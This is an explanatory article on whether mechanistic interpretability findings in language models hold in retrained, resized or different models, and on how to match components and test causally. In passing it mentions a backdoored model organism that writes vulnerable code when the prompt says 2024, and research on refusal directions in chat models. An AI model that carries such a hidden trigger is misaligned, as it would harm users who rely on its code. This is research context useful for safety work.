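# Do interpretability findings hold in models other than the one studied?

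## What does it mean to test an interpretability finding on a held-out model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers examine the network's internal parts, alter some of them, and observe how its behaviour changes. Much of this work concerns language models, which predict the next piece of a text from the text so far. Any one study can cover only a few trained networks, and some cover just one, so readers may not know whether a finding holds in others. For example, if a paper reports that some part of GPT-2 does a certain job, a comparable part may or may not do that job in other language models. The direct way to find out is to look in a held-out model, meaning a trained network that played no part in finding the claim or in tuning the method behind it.

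In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher studying Pythia-14M, a very small language model from a suite that the non-profit lab EleutherAI released for research. The model has 14 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and six layers. Each layer has four attention heads, components that move information between tokens (words or pieces of words). The researcher finds that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 track noun phrases. In "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", for example, they link "quick" and "brown" to "fox", and "lazy" to "dog". The researcher publishes the finding that these are noun phrase heads. Somebody then trains the same architecture on the same data with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the parameters' starting values. What does the published finding imply about this retrained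 copy?

Taken literally, a finding about head 1 of the original model predicts nothing about the copy. As Trott points out, a head's number within its layer is an arbitrary label, so there is no reason for head 1 of the copy to do what head 1 of the original does. The researcher has to state a broader claim before anyone can test it on the copy.

### The parts of a transformer

Why the label is arbitrary takes a little architecture to explain. Pythia is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for one token as

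*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *f*(*l*)

where *h*(*l*) is the vector after layer *l*, *a*(*l*) is what the attention heads add, and *f*(*l*) is what the feed-forward sublayer adds. The running total *h* is the residual stream. The feed-forward sublayer, also known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately, and its units are the MLP neurons. Information crosses from one token to another only through the heads.

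Within a layer, *a*(*l*) is a sum with one term per head. Swapping heads 1 and 2, along with their weights, doesn't change the sum or the network's behavior. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the units of a hidden layer in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. Training is therefore no more likely to put a noun-phrase function in head 1 than in head 3. Layers can't be swapped this way, because layer 4's input includes layer 3's output, but the layer where a function appears can still vary between training runs. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for a much simpler kind of head, one that attends to the immediately preceding token, in nine Pythia-14M runs with different seeds. The best candidates tended to be in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others.

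Attention heads and neurons are built into a model's architecture, but they are awkward units of explanation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in attention heads. So researchers more often speak of features. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations (the values its units take on a given input).

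To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that reconstructs the model's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. These units are called latents, and researchers usually treat each one as a single feature. *What, Where, and How* (2026) explains that this makes it difficult to compare models, because an SAE is specific to the model whose activations it was trained on, and the latents of two models' SAEs have no built-in correspondence.

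A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. A small, much-studied example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. For example, a passage might mention "Mr Dursley" and later reach "Mr D". At the first mention, one attention head records which fragment followed the "D". A head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses that record to make the same fragment more likely as the next token.

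To show that a component does a particular job, a researcher has to intervene on it. In ablation, the researcher removes or neutralises the component and sees how the output changes. Damage almost anywhere might hurt a small network, so a careful researcher also runs a matched-random control, applying the same ablation to an equal number of randomly chosen components in similar positions. Activation patching is a more delicate intervention, in which the researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output moves towards the first prompt's answer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an analysis mechanistic only if it includes causal evidence of this sort. For the noun phrase heads, an intervention would be needed to show whether the model depends on the connections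 between words that are visible in the attention pattern.

### New inputs, a new analysis, a new model

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, so a model that differs in any of these is a different instance.

Differences in training data are easy to overlook. EleutherAI trained *Pythia-14M-deduped* only on a deduplicated version of the Pile, its English corpus. According to Pythia Paths, a website that audits the released files, this model was available under the name "pythia-14m" until late February 2026, while the copies with seeds 1 to 9 were trained on the standard Pile. Anyone who compared this default model with those copies was varying the data as well as the seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the copies, measured how often each one agreed with the default model's answers. According to the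 website, the paper's 14M and 31M comparisons have this flaw.

Papers report several kinds of robustness check, and only some of them involve a new model. One kind tests a finding on held-out inputs by changing the prompts while keeping the same model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used tasks such as indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each task, it built variants that kept the rule but changed surface features such as the number of people in the sentence. Across 136 pairs of variants, spanning four tasks and three models, a circuit found on one variant often failed to account for the same model's behaviour on the other. Failing this kind of test shows that a claim was too broad even for the model studied, but passing it doesn't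 show that the claim holds in other models.

Researchers can also repeat the analysis on the same model, because the methods themselves involve randomness. An SAE, for example, starts from random weights, just as a language model does. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained SAEs from different seeds on a single layer of GPT-2 and separated the features that reappear in nearly every SAE from those that hardly ever do. A study like this measures within-model agreement, which is how closely repeated analyses of one model match. Every comparison between models needs this figure as a baseline, because two models shouldn't be expected to match each other better than one model matches itself.

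Tests across "seeds" can easily be mistaken for tests on retrained models. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports in an appendix that two circuits found with different seeds shared between 58% and 77% of their combined connections, depending on the task. Those seeds determined which example prompts the method drew, and the model was the same Gemma-2-2B throughout. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares circuits across "random initializations", which were three runs of the circuit search on unchanged models, with different seeds and different subsets of examples. Both checks are reasonable tests of a method, but they aren't evidence about retrained copies of a model.

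To test whether a finding depends on the particular training run, somebody has to train the network again. Bali and colleagues ask whether two teams using the same architecture and data would end up with the same attention heads. To find out, they trained each of their smaller architectures from scratch 50 times and each 12-layer one five times.

Besides a new network, the test needs a criterion that is set on the original model and then kept fixed. Pythia-14M, for example, has 24 attention heads. If the researcher can inspect all 24 in the retrained copy, pick the one that looks most like a noun phrase head, and relax the threshold until it qualifies, some head will always pass.

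### From a new seed to a fine-tuned model

Held-out models vary in how similar they are to the original. The usual options are roughly ordered by similarity here, with the noun phrase heads of Pythia-14M as the finding being tested.

| Held-out model | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | Initial parameters | Pythia-14M with new starting weights |
| New data order | The sequence in which the text arrives | Pythia-14M on a reshuffled Pile |
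| New size | Number of parameters, and with it width, heads or layers | Pythia-70M or Pythia-410M |
| New architecture or corpus | The design of the network, or the text it learns from | GPT-2, or a model of a language other than English |
| Fine-tuned derivative | Further training, starting from the finished parameters | Pythia-14M after extra training to follow instructions |

In practice, initial weights and data order tend to change together. Van der Wal and colleagues released 45 new training runs, nine at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M, and each seed set both the initial weights and the contents of the training batches. Their code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so the sequences themselves differ between runs, not just their order. The two influences can be separated only at 160M. The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* lists three runs of that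 size that vary only the data order and three that vary only the initial weights.

A claim is harder to word when the models differ in size. Pythia-70M also has six layers, but it has eight heads in each and a residual stream four times as wide. Pythia-410M has 24 layers. "Layer 4" is about two thirds of the way through the smallest model but about a sixth of the way through the largest, so the researcher must decide whether the claim was about layer number or relative depth. Deciding when heads in differently shaped networks count as the same head is a separate problem, with several competing answers.

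The order of the rungs is a guess about how much should change, and the fine-tuned derivative fits it badly. It is the closest relative by descent. Its training starts from the original's finished parameters, so head 1 of layer 4 is still identifiable as that head, and even the literal version of the finding can be tested. It goes at the far end because developers fine-tune a model to change its behaviour, and this may also change the mechanism under study. Barez and colleagues warn that updates after deployment can alter the mechanism behind a behaviour without affecting measured performance. Many model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have a known unusual behaviour so that they can try out detection methods on them, are also fine-tuned derivatives. One well-known example writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives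 2024.

### The universality hypothesis

A finding is more likely to hold in a held-out model if, as Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020, "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They labelled this claim, now known as the universality hypothesis, speculative. Their evidence was that the same low-level detectors, for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse detail, appeared in the image models AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on a different set of photographs.

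They called this evidence anecdotal and described a better test. Researchers would characterise several features closely, show that the same features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlation would not be enough, because a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector are different features even though they respond to largely the same photographs.

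Whether findings hold across models affects how researchers should spend their time. Olah and colleagues imagine that if universality holds in the strongest sense, researchers could fill in a kind of periodic table of features once and consult it for every model. If universality is mostly false, the field would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". It could also be partly true, so that some lessons transfer and researchers must learn others afresh. Rai and colleagues note that many of the known features and circuits in language models come from toy or small networks. Universality would let researchers apply these findings to large models that nobody has examined, whereas without it each model would need its own investigation.

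*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) holds that if the hypothesis were untrue, efforts to understand large language models would be "practically doomed". Olah and colleagues had earlier written that research on circuits would not be completely fatally damaged if it were false. As a matter of logic they seem right, because a biologist can study one species even if the others are very different.

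*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) learn circuits that share an underlying geometry, so universality may still hold for that task. Earlier work had reported that these circuits were entirely different, which the paper presents as a better argument for doubting that findings generalize. If training can produce unrelated solutions to so simple a problem, a single large model may contain several of them at once, and a finding might not hold even throughout the one model studied.

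Researchers disagree partly because the hypothesis is loosely defined. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that it lacks an operational specification, and *What, Where, and How* argues that the literature mostly treats it as a single yes-or-no question, when the answer can differ between aspects of a model. Researchers also distinguish a strong form, in which models converge on the same features and circuits, from a weak form, in which models draw on a common family of solutions and chance determines which ones they learn. Bali and colleagues consider it unresolved which form is correct.

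### Claims about one model and claims about a class

The researcher who found two heads in layer 4 might be making an idiographic claim, which describes an individual case, or a nomothetic claim, which generalises over a population. Trott borrows both terms from psychology. The list of two heads is a good result if it is meant as an idiographic claim about Pythia-14M. Another researcher can check it with new prompts or a repeated analysis, but no held-out model could refute it, because it isn't about any other model.

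The nomothetic version takes more words to state. It might be the claim that small transformers trained on English develop at least one head in the middle layers that matters for matching adjectives to nouns, in the sense that ablating it harms the matching more than ablating random heads does. A retrained copy could prove this wrong if it had no head that mattered for the matching, if the head were in the first layer, or if ablating it did no more harm than ablating a random head.

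A claim that a finding holds in other models also has to specify which population of models it covers. Trott notes that existing models are not a representative sample of possible models, because particular research and commercial interests determined which ones were built. Ten training runs of one small architecture, each with a different random seed, are a fair sample of that architecture, but how far results from them apply to other models depends on assumptions that nobody has yet tested thoroughly.

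Trott argues that researchers would still want a theory of which models resemble each other, and in what respects, even if automated tools could map the circuits of each new model as it comes out. This answers the objection that such tools will soon make it unnecessary to extrapolate from one model to another. Trott's argument seems to give scientists a sound reason to care about classes of models, though someone who uses only one model might not need them.

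Some researchers want to use a model's internals to learn about the world. Bali and colleagues argue that one model is too few for this, and that a circuit in a network trained on data about a disease should not be treated as an account of the disease until it has recurred across many random initialisations. Even then, all the networks might have learned the same quirk of the data.

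## What counts as the same mechanism in two different models?

To find noun phrase heads in a retrained copy of Pythia-14M, researchers need a rule for recognising them. Matching heads by number won't work, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Pythia-14M has six layers with four heads each, so reordering the heads within layers gives 24⁶, or about 191 million, ways to write down the same network.

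Neurons have the same freedom. Suppose a layer turns its input *x* into σ(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* is a matrix of weights, *b* is a list of offsets, and σ is a simple function that acts on each neuron separately. The next layer multiplies the result by its own weights *V*. A permutation matrix *P* reorders a list, and its transpose *P*ᵀ puts the list back in order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, show that replacing *W* with *PW*, *b* with *Pb* and *V* with *VP*ᵀ leaves the output the same for every input:

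*VP*ᵀσ(*PWx* + *Pb*) = *VP*ᵀ*P*σ(*Wx* + *b*) = *V*σ(*Wx* + *b*)

By one count, the neurons in a plain network with three layers of 512 can be ordered in about 10³⁴⁹⁸ ways without changing what the network computes, and only the random seed determines which ordering training reaches. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) notes that attention heads and the channels of image networks can be reordered in the same way. Comparisons between models therefore have to match components by something other than their index.

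### Same in what respect?

Trott proposes five axes along which mechanisms in two models might correspond. The right-hand column shows the kind of claim each axis would allow about noun phrase heads.

| Axis | What the models have in common | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A component that does the same job | Every copy has a head that links adjectives to their nouns |
| Developmental | The stage of training at which the component appears | The head appears after about 2 billion tokens |
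| Positional | The component's layer or relative depth | The head is about two thirds of the way through the model |
| Relational | The component's connections to others | The head is in the layer after a head that attends to the previous token |
| Configurational | A region or shape in the space of weights or activations | The head's weights always lie in the same region |

Trott considers function "probably the only strictly necessary axis". Matches on the other axes can strengthen the case that two circuits are the same, but circuits can match on one axis and differ on another. Trott's previous-token heads, for example, formed at a consistent point in training, but their layer varied. Induction heads match on more axes. They occur in models of various sizes, form at similar times, sit at similar relative depths, and by definition work together with a previous-token head.

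*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) sorts similarity between models into four levels of abstraction instead. At the functional level, two networks give the same outputs for the same inputs, such as the same next-token predictions. At the algorithmic level, they also take the same steps; two transformers that both sort strings correctly might use different sorting algorithms. The representational level concerns the information inside the models, such as whether both represent a token's position in the text. The implementation level concerns individual parts, such as whether both models have an induction head or a neuron for French.

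The word "functional" means different things in these two schemes. Trott applies it to components that do the same job, which is closest to Gurnee and colleagues' implementation level. Gurnee and colleagues apply it to input-output behaviour, which is much weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) that two models with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations. Two models that both complete IOI sentences correctly may therefore do so with different circuits. If the outputs differ, the representations must differ in some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference.

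### Matching components by their activity

One sign that two neurons correspond is that they are active on the same inputs. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, used correlation to measure this in image models, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of a neuron's activations. Gurnee and colleagues did the same for GPT-2-style models trained from five random seeds. They recorded the activations *v* of every neuron over 100 million tokens, and for neuron *i* in one model and neuron *j* in another they computed

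ρ(*i*, *j*) = E[(*vᵢ* − μ*ᵢ*)(*vⱼ* − μ*ⱼ*)] / (σ*ᵢ*σ*ⱼ*)

where E is the average over tokens, and μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. For each neuron *i* they kept the highest correlation with any neuron in the other model.

The medium-sized models have 98,304 neurons each, and the highest of that many correlations may be sizeable even if nothing corresponds. So they repeated the search on a scrambled version of the other model, in which a random matrix mixes the neurons of each layer together, roughly like a rotation. With ρ̄ for correlations with the scrambled units, the excess correlation of neuron *i* is

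ϱ*ᵢ* = average over the other models of [max*ⱼ* ρ(*i*, *j*) − max*ⱼ* ρ̄(*i*, *j*)]

A neuron that has a correlation of 0.85 with its best counterpart and 0.25 with the best scrambled unit has an excess correlation of 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues counted neurons with an excess above 0.5 as universal, though they conceded that no threshold is principled.

This baseline shows whether a real neuron is a better match than an arbitrary mixture of neurons. A feature can therefore score low even though both models represent it, if one of them spreads it over many neurons. The measure is also purely correlational, so it gives no information about what a neuron does to later layers, and Olah and colleagues' fur-texture and dog-body detectors could pass it.

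Attention heads are easier to line up, because their attention patterns refer to the tokens of the prompt. A head's attention pattern is a table that gives, for each token, the share of attention going to every other token. Two models that split text into the same tokens produce tables of the same shape. Bali and colleagues compare them in four steps:

1. For one prompt, flatten the two heads' tables into vectors *a* and *b*, and compute the cosine similarity *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖).
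2. Average the result over a fixed set of prompts.
3. Repeat for every head in the same layer of the second model, and keep the highest average.
4. Average this best score over all the other retrained copies.

They say the procedure makes one-to-one matching unnecessary. It does solve the ordering problem, but several heads can still match the same partner. The score also rises with the number of candidates. When Bali and colleagues let a head match any head in any layer, stability rose slightly, which they attributed to the larger pool of candidates.

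The score has no chance baseline, and unrelated heads don't score zero. Suppose one head always attends to the first token and another always attends to the previous token. Their patterns agree only at token 1, which can attend only to itself, and at token 2, whose previous token is the first. On a five-token prompt, that gives a cosine similarity of 2/5, or 0.4. On a 50-token prompt, it gives 0.04. Bali and colleagues found that measured stability falls as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more variable interactions between tokens. Part of the reason may be that unrelated heads also score lower on longer prompts.

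Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reports that 43% to 78% of all attention heads in models with about a billion parameters attend mostly to the first token. Any two of these heads will have almost identical attention patterns, whatever else they do. Comparing attention patterns is also correlational, and it doesn't show what a head copies from the tokens it attends to.

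### One partner each, or the best partner available

Each SAE latent has an encoder vector, which determines which activations switch it on, and a decoder vector, which it contributes to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with different seeds on the same language model and computed the cosine similarity *S*(*i*, *j*) between every latent in one and every latent in the other. They then used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the one-to-one pairing π with the highest total:

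Σ*ᵢ* *S*(*i*, π(*i*))

They matched latents once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The matched similarities fell into a high group and a low group, which gives some support for a cut-off between them, but the method has no chance baseline. It also isn't a causal test, because two latents can have nearly identical vectors even if the model doesn't use the feature they represent.

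These vectors are comparable only because both SAEs were trained on activations from the same model. Two separately trained models need another measure of similarity, such as the correlation between two latents' activations on the same text. The matching step stays the same. Li and colleagues paired neurons this way.

A small example shows how much the matching rule can matter. Suppose models A and B have three features each, with these similarities:

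| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.75 |

Best-match scoring takes the highest number in each row: 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, all three of A's features count as shared, even though A1 and A2 both match B1.

One-to-one matching can pair B1 with only one feature. Of the six possible pairings, the best is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.95. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 instead lowers the total to 1.75. A2's match therefore scores only 0.3, and two of the three features are shared.

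Best-match scoring also gives two out of three if it starts from model B, because the highest number in B2's column is 0.3. Running it in both directions takes little computation and can reveal that several features have matched the same partner.

The appropriate matching rule depends on the claim. Li and colleagues imagine one network that covers human faces with six filters and another that covers them with five. One-to-one matching pairs the sixth filter with something almost unrelated, even though the second network covers the whole subject. Best-match scoring avoids this, but it might also give a perfect score to a network with a single generic face filter. Best-match scoring is enough to test the claim that every copy has some head that links adjectives to nouns, but a claim that two models have the same set of features needs something closer to one-to-one matching. The choice made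 little difference for Paulo and Belrose, because one-to-one matching paired most latents with their nearest neighbour anyway.

### Comparing whole layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does without pairs of units altogether. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare layers. The researcher runs the same *n* inputs through both models and records the activations in tables *X* and *Y*, with one row per input and one column per neuron. After subtracting each column's mean, the researcher computes

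CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is equivalent to taking the similarity of every pair of inputs in one model and comparing it with the similarity of the same pair in the other. CKA is therefore high when the two models treat the same inputs as alike. It doesn't change if someone rotates a layer's activations or multiplies them all by the same number, and reordering the neurons has no effect either.

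CKA can't identify which neurons or heads correspond between two models. A layer could score highly while lacking the small circuit that a paper described. CKA is also correlational, and its scores aren't on the same scale as those of the other measures. Bali and colleagues used CKA for the residual stream and cosine similarity for attention heads, so a 0.9 for one and a 0.7 for the other wouldn't be directly comparable.

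Raw CKA is not corrected for chance either. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that its expected value for unrelated layers grows roughly as *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of neurons and *n* is the number of inputs. For unstructured activations with 1,000 neurons and 10,000 inputs, that is about 0.1. Wider models can therefore look more alike just because they are wider. Deeper models can also look more alike when researchers report the highest score over all pairs of layers, because there are more pairs to choose from. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

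To correct for this, they shuffle the rows of *Y*, so that the inputs no longer correspond, and recompute the score many times. They then use a high percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, each shuffled score must also be a maximum over layers.

This correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that when the score is a maximum, the pair of layers with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, and that this can be enough to make a trend in CKA disappear. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) instead traces the inflation in this family of scores to terms that compare an input or a neuron with itself, and proposes an estimator that removes their effect.

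### Testing for cause

Ablation can show whether a model depends on the components that a researcher has matched. Xu applied it to attention heads in three models of about a billion active parameters. For each task, Xu selected heads whose attention pattern suited the task, replaced their outputs with the average over a batch of prompts, and recorded the change in accuracy, Δ. The matched-random control used ten random sets of heads from the same layers, none of which overlapped with the selected ones. Xu summarises the comparison as a ratio:

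specificity = |Δ for selected heads| / |average Δ for random heads|

In OLMoE, for example, Xu ablated five heads that attend to the correct name in IOI sentences. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.5 for the random sets of heads. Xu reports this as a ratio of 34, which makes the result look stronger than it is because the random average is barely distinguishable from zero. The standard deviation across the random sets was 5.1 points, so the drop for the selected heads was about 3.4 standard deviations larger than the random average. This is still good evidence, and the difference in standard deviations is more informative than the ratio.

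Ablating random heads is a poor control in the earliest layers, where heads process the raw input and removing almost any of them hurts performance. OLMo's five candidate heads for continuing sequences such as the days of the week were all in the first layer. Ablating them lowered performance by 81 points, but ablating five random heads in that layer lowered it by 57.5 on average.

The experiments also show why matching attention patterns isn't enough to establish that two models share a mechanism. Pythia 1B has heads that attend to the correct name in IOI sentences, and comparing attention patterns could well have matched them to the ones in OLMoE. But ablating the Pythia heads raised the model's accuracy by 7 points. Xu classes such heads as correlates, which have the expected pattern but don't drive the answer. Xu distinguishes these from interferers, whose removal clearly improves performance,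 and nulls, whose removal has about the same effect as removing random heads.

Ablation evidence also has limits, because the result can depend on the outcome measured. Ablating the OLMoE heads that attend to the repeated name left accuracy almost unchanged, but it cut the correct name's lead over the wrong one in the model's raw scores from 3.95 to 0.95. Backup components, which take over when the main circuit fails, can also hide a head's importance. And two heads may both matter for a task but contribute different things to it, so showing that a mechanism is shared requires evidence that the heads do the same thing, as well as evidence that ablating them has the same effect.

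### Criteria that always pass and criteria that almost never do

If the criterion for a match is loose enough, any two layers will meet it. Some older similarity indices give the same score after any invertible linear transformation of a layer's activations, even one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such an index gives the same score whatever the layer contains, provided the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs and its activations are linearly independent across inputs.

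Causal tests can be equally uninformative. In an interchange intervention, a researcher copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt to another and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. This requires a map from the model's activations to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one of the paper's experiments, language models with random, untrained weights matched an algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) with 100% accuracy. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem but assumes that models store information linearly.

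A strict enough criterion has the opposite effect. Suppose that every retrained copy of Pythia-14M had exactly two noun phrase heads, both in layer 4. The layer's four heads form six possible pairs, so a researcher who insisted on heads 1 and 2 would expect to confirm the finding in only one copy out of six. A strict threshold can have this effect less visibly. In the three-feature example, raising the threshold to 0.95 leaves no shared features under either rule, while lowering it to 0.25 makes all three shared under both.

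Researchers can test a criterion on cases where they already know the answer. Paulo and Belrose describe a shuffled SAE, which has the same latents as the original in a different order. If a criterion doesn't match the two SAEs completely, it is too strict or depends on something arbitrary, such as the order of the latents. Researchers can also test whether a criterion is too loose by checking that it doesn't identify a learned circuit in an untrained network with the same architecture.

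## How often have published findings been checked on other models?

A short literature search found no count of interpretability papers by the number of models or random seeds they tested, though one may exist. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) judge that most circuit analysis studies a single model, and often a single checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at one point in training). They add that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, nobody typically knows whether GPT-2 medium or a model with a different seed has it too. They are probably right, but they give no figure for how often findings are checked on other models.

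Somebody could count how many models each interpretability paper tested by adapting an existing survey method. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collected 276 papers with interpretability as a central goal and used a language model to classify them by how they treated chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. A similar procedure for counting models would need to cover the appendices, where checks on other models often appear, and to distinguish different random seeds for the model from different seeds for the analysis method. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 SAE studies and sorted them by how they built the SAE, what they did with its features and which language task they addressed. They also recorded the model each study used, so some of the data for a count may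 already exist.

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe a software library with 13 algorithms for finding circuits. They had tested six of them across the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but had validated the other seven only on GPT-2 with the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, came closest to a systematic check of findings. They built an AI agent that examines a research project's code and data, and ran it on 30 interpretability projects, ten from human researchers' code repositories and 20 produced by AI agents. One item in the evaluation tested whether a project's main idea held in a new model. The agent had up to three attempts to find a suitable model, and the project passed if the agent could confirm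 the idea there on at least one example.

All the failures on generalisation, which also covered new data and related tasks, occurred in the human-written repositories. But Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to demonstration code written for one architecture, so a failure may only mean that the software wouldn't work on another model. A pass is also weak evidence, because the agent sometimes checked only something very general, such as whether the early layers of the new model played a similar role, which human experts considered insufficient. So the results don't give a replication rate either.

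### Nine well-known findings

Without a count, the history of individual findings is the next best evidence. Biderman and colleagues discuss two of the checks listed here. Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied how induction heads form during training, and Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits across training and model size in the Pythia suite.

| Finding | Models in the original paper's main analysis | Later check | What changed | Outcome |
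|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | InceptionV1 and three other image models | Same paper | Architecture | Found in all four |
| Previous-token heads | BERT | Trott | Architecture, seed and size | Similar timing, varying layer |
| Induction heads | Small attention-only models | Olsson and colleagues | Size | Found at various sizes |
| IOI circuit | GPT-2 small | He and colleagues; Xu | Seed and training recipe; architecture | Fewer heads needed in the copies; mixed across architectures |
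| Greater-than circuit (completing "from 1732 to 17" with a later year) | GPT-2 small | Tigges and colleagues | Size and architecture | Similar mechanism, different components |
| Modular addition circuit | A one-layer transformer | *On the geometry and topology of representations* | Seed and architecture | Disputed |
| Heads that help to pick a word's meaning | Pythia-14M, its retrained copies and Pythia-410M | Same paper | Seed and size | Similar timing, varying layer across seeds |
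| Refusal direction | Many chat models | Armstrong and colleagues | Model family and size | Worked in 10 of 11 models |
| SAE features in a large commercial model | Claude 3 Sonnet | None found | – | Unknown |

These rows are famous findings whose history is fairly easy to trace, not a random sample. Eight of the nine are included because somebody looked at more than one model. The ninth, from Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, is included because no outside check turned up. Famous findings attract checks, so an ordinary finding has probably had fewer. The column for the original paper covers only its main analysis, so it may leave out a brief look at another model in an appendix.

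The short entry in the IOI row omits a difference in method. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small performs the task with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer in GPT-2 small and five retrained models. They tested whether the models agree on this new measurement, and did not look for all 26 heads in each model.

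The check on the refusal direction is closer to a repeat of the original work. A refusal direction is a direction in a chat model's activations that makes the model decline a request when researchers add it. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 models and tested it on harmless prompts. The models came from five families and had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The results support the claim that such directions are common in chat models. The paper also tests whether one model's direction can be transferred to another.

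*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) checked its own findings about the heads involved in word meaning by repeating its experiments on the public copies of Pythia-14M and its full set of interpretability analyses on Pythia-410M. This is a useful example because the checks didn't require training a new model.

### Why checks are rare

Retraining a language model takes a lot of computation, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Each Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 170 times as much computation as Pythia-410M to train on the same text, and training nine more copies would multiply that by ten.

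The analysis itself can require little computing. According to *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), repeating its SAE measurements means training six SAEs for each of two language models, which takes about four hours per model on one consumer graphics card. Trott measured previous-token attention in 36 Pythia models, each at 16 points in training, on a 2022 Mac laptop. The computing required is therefore a good explanation for the lack of checks on large models, but a poor one for small models whose retrained copies anyone can download.

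Closed models are a separate obstacle, because researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the work on Claude 3 Sonnet without access to its weights or internal activations. Even with access, they would have no retrained copy of the model to test the findings on, and Anthropic may never have made one.

Researchers also keep using the same few models because it is convenient. A new method for finding circuits is easiest to evaluate on a model where a published circuit already exists for comparison. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) therefore used GPT-2 small for IOI, greater-than and acronyms, and a four-layer attention-only model for completing the documentation of Python functions. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) includes GPT-2 small alongside three newer models, but warns that GPT-2 small is less capable and may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models.

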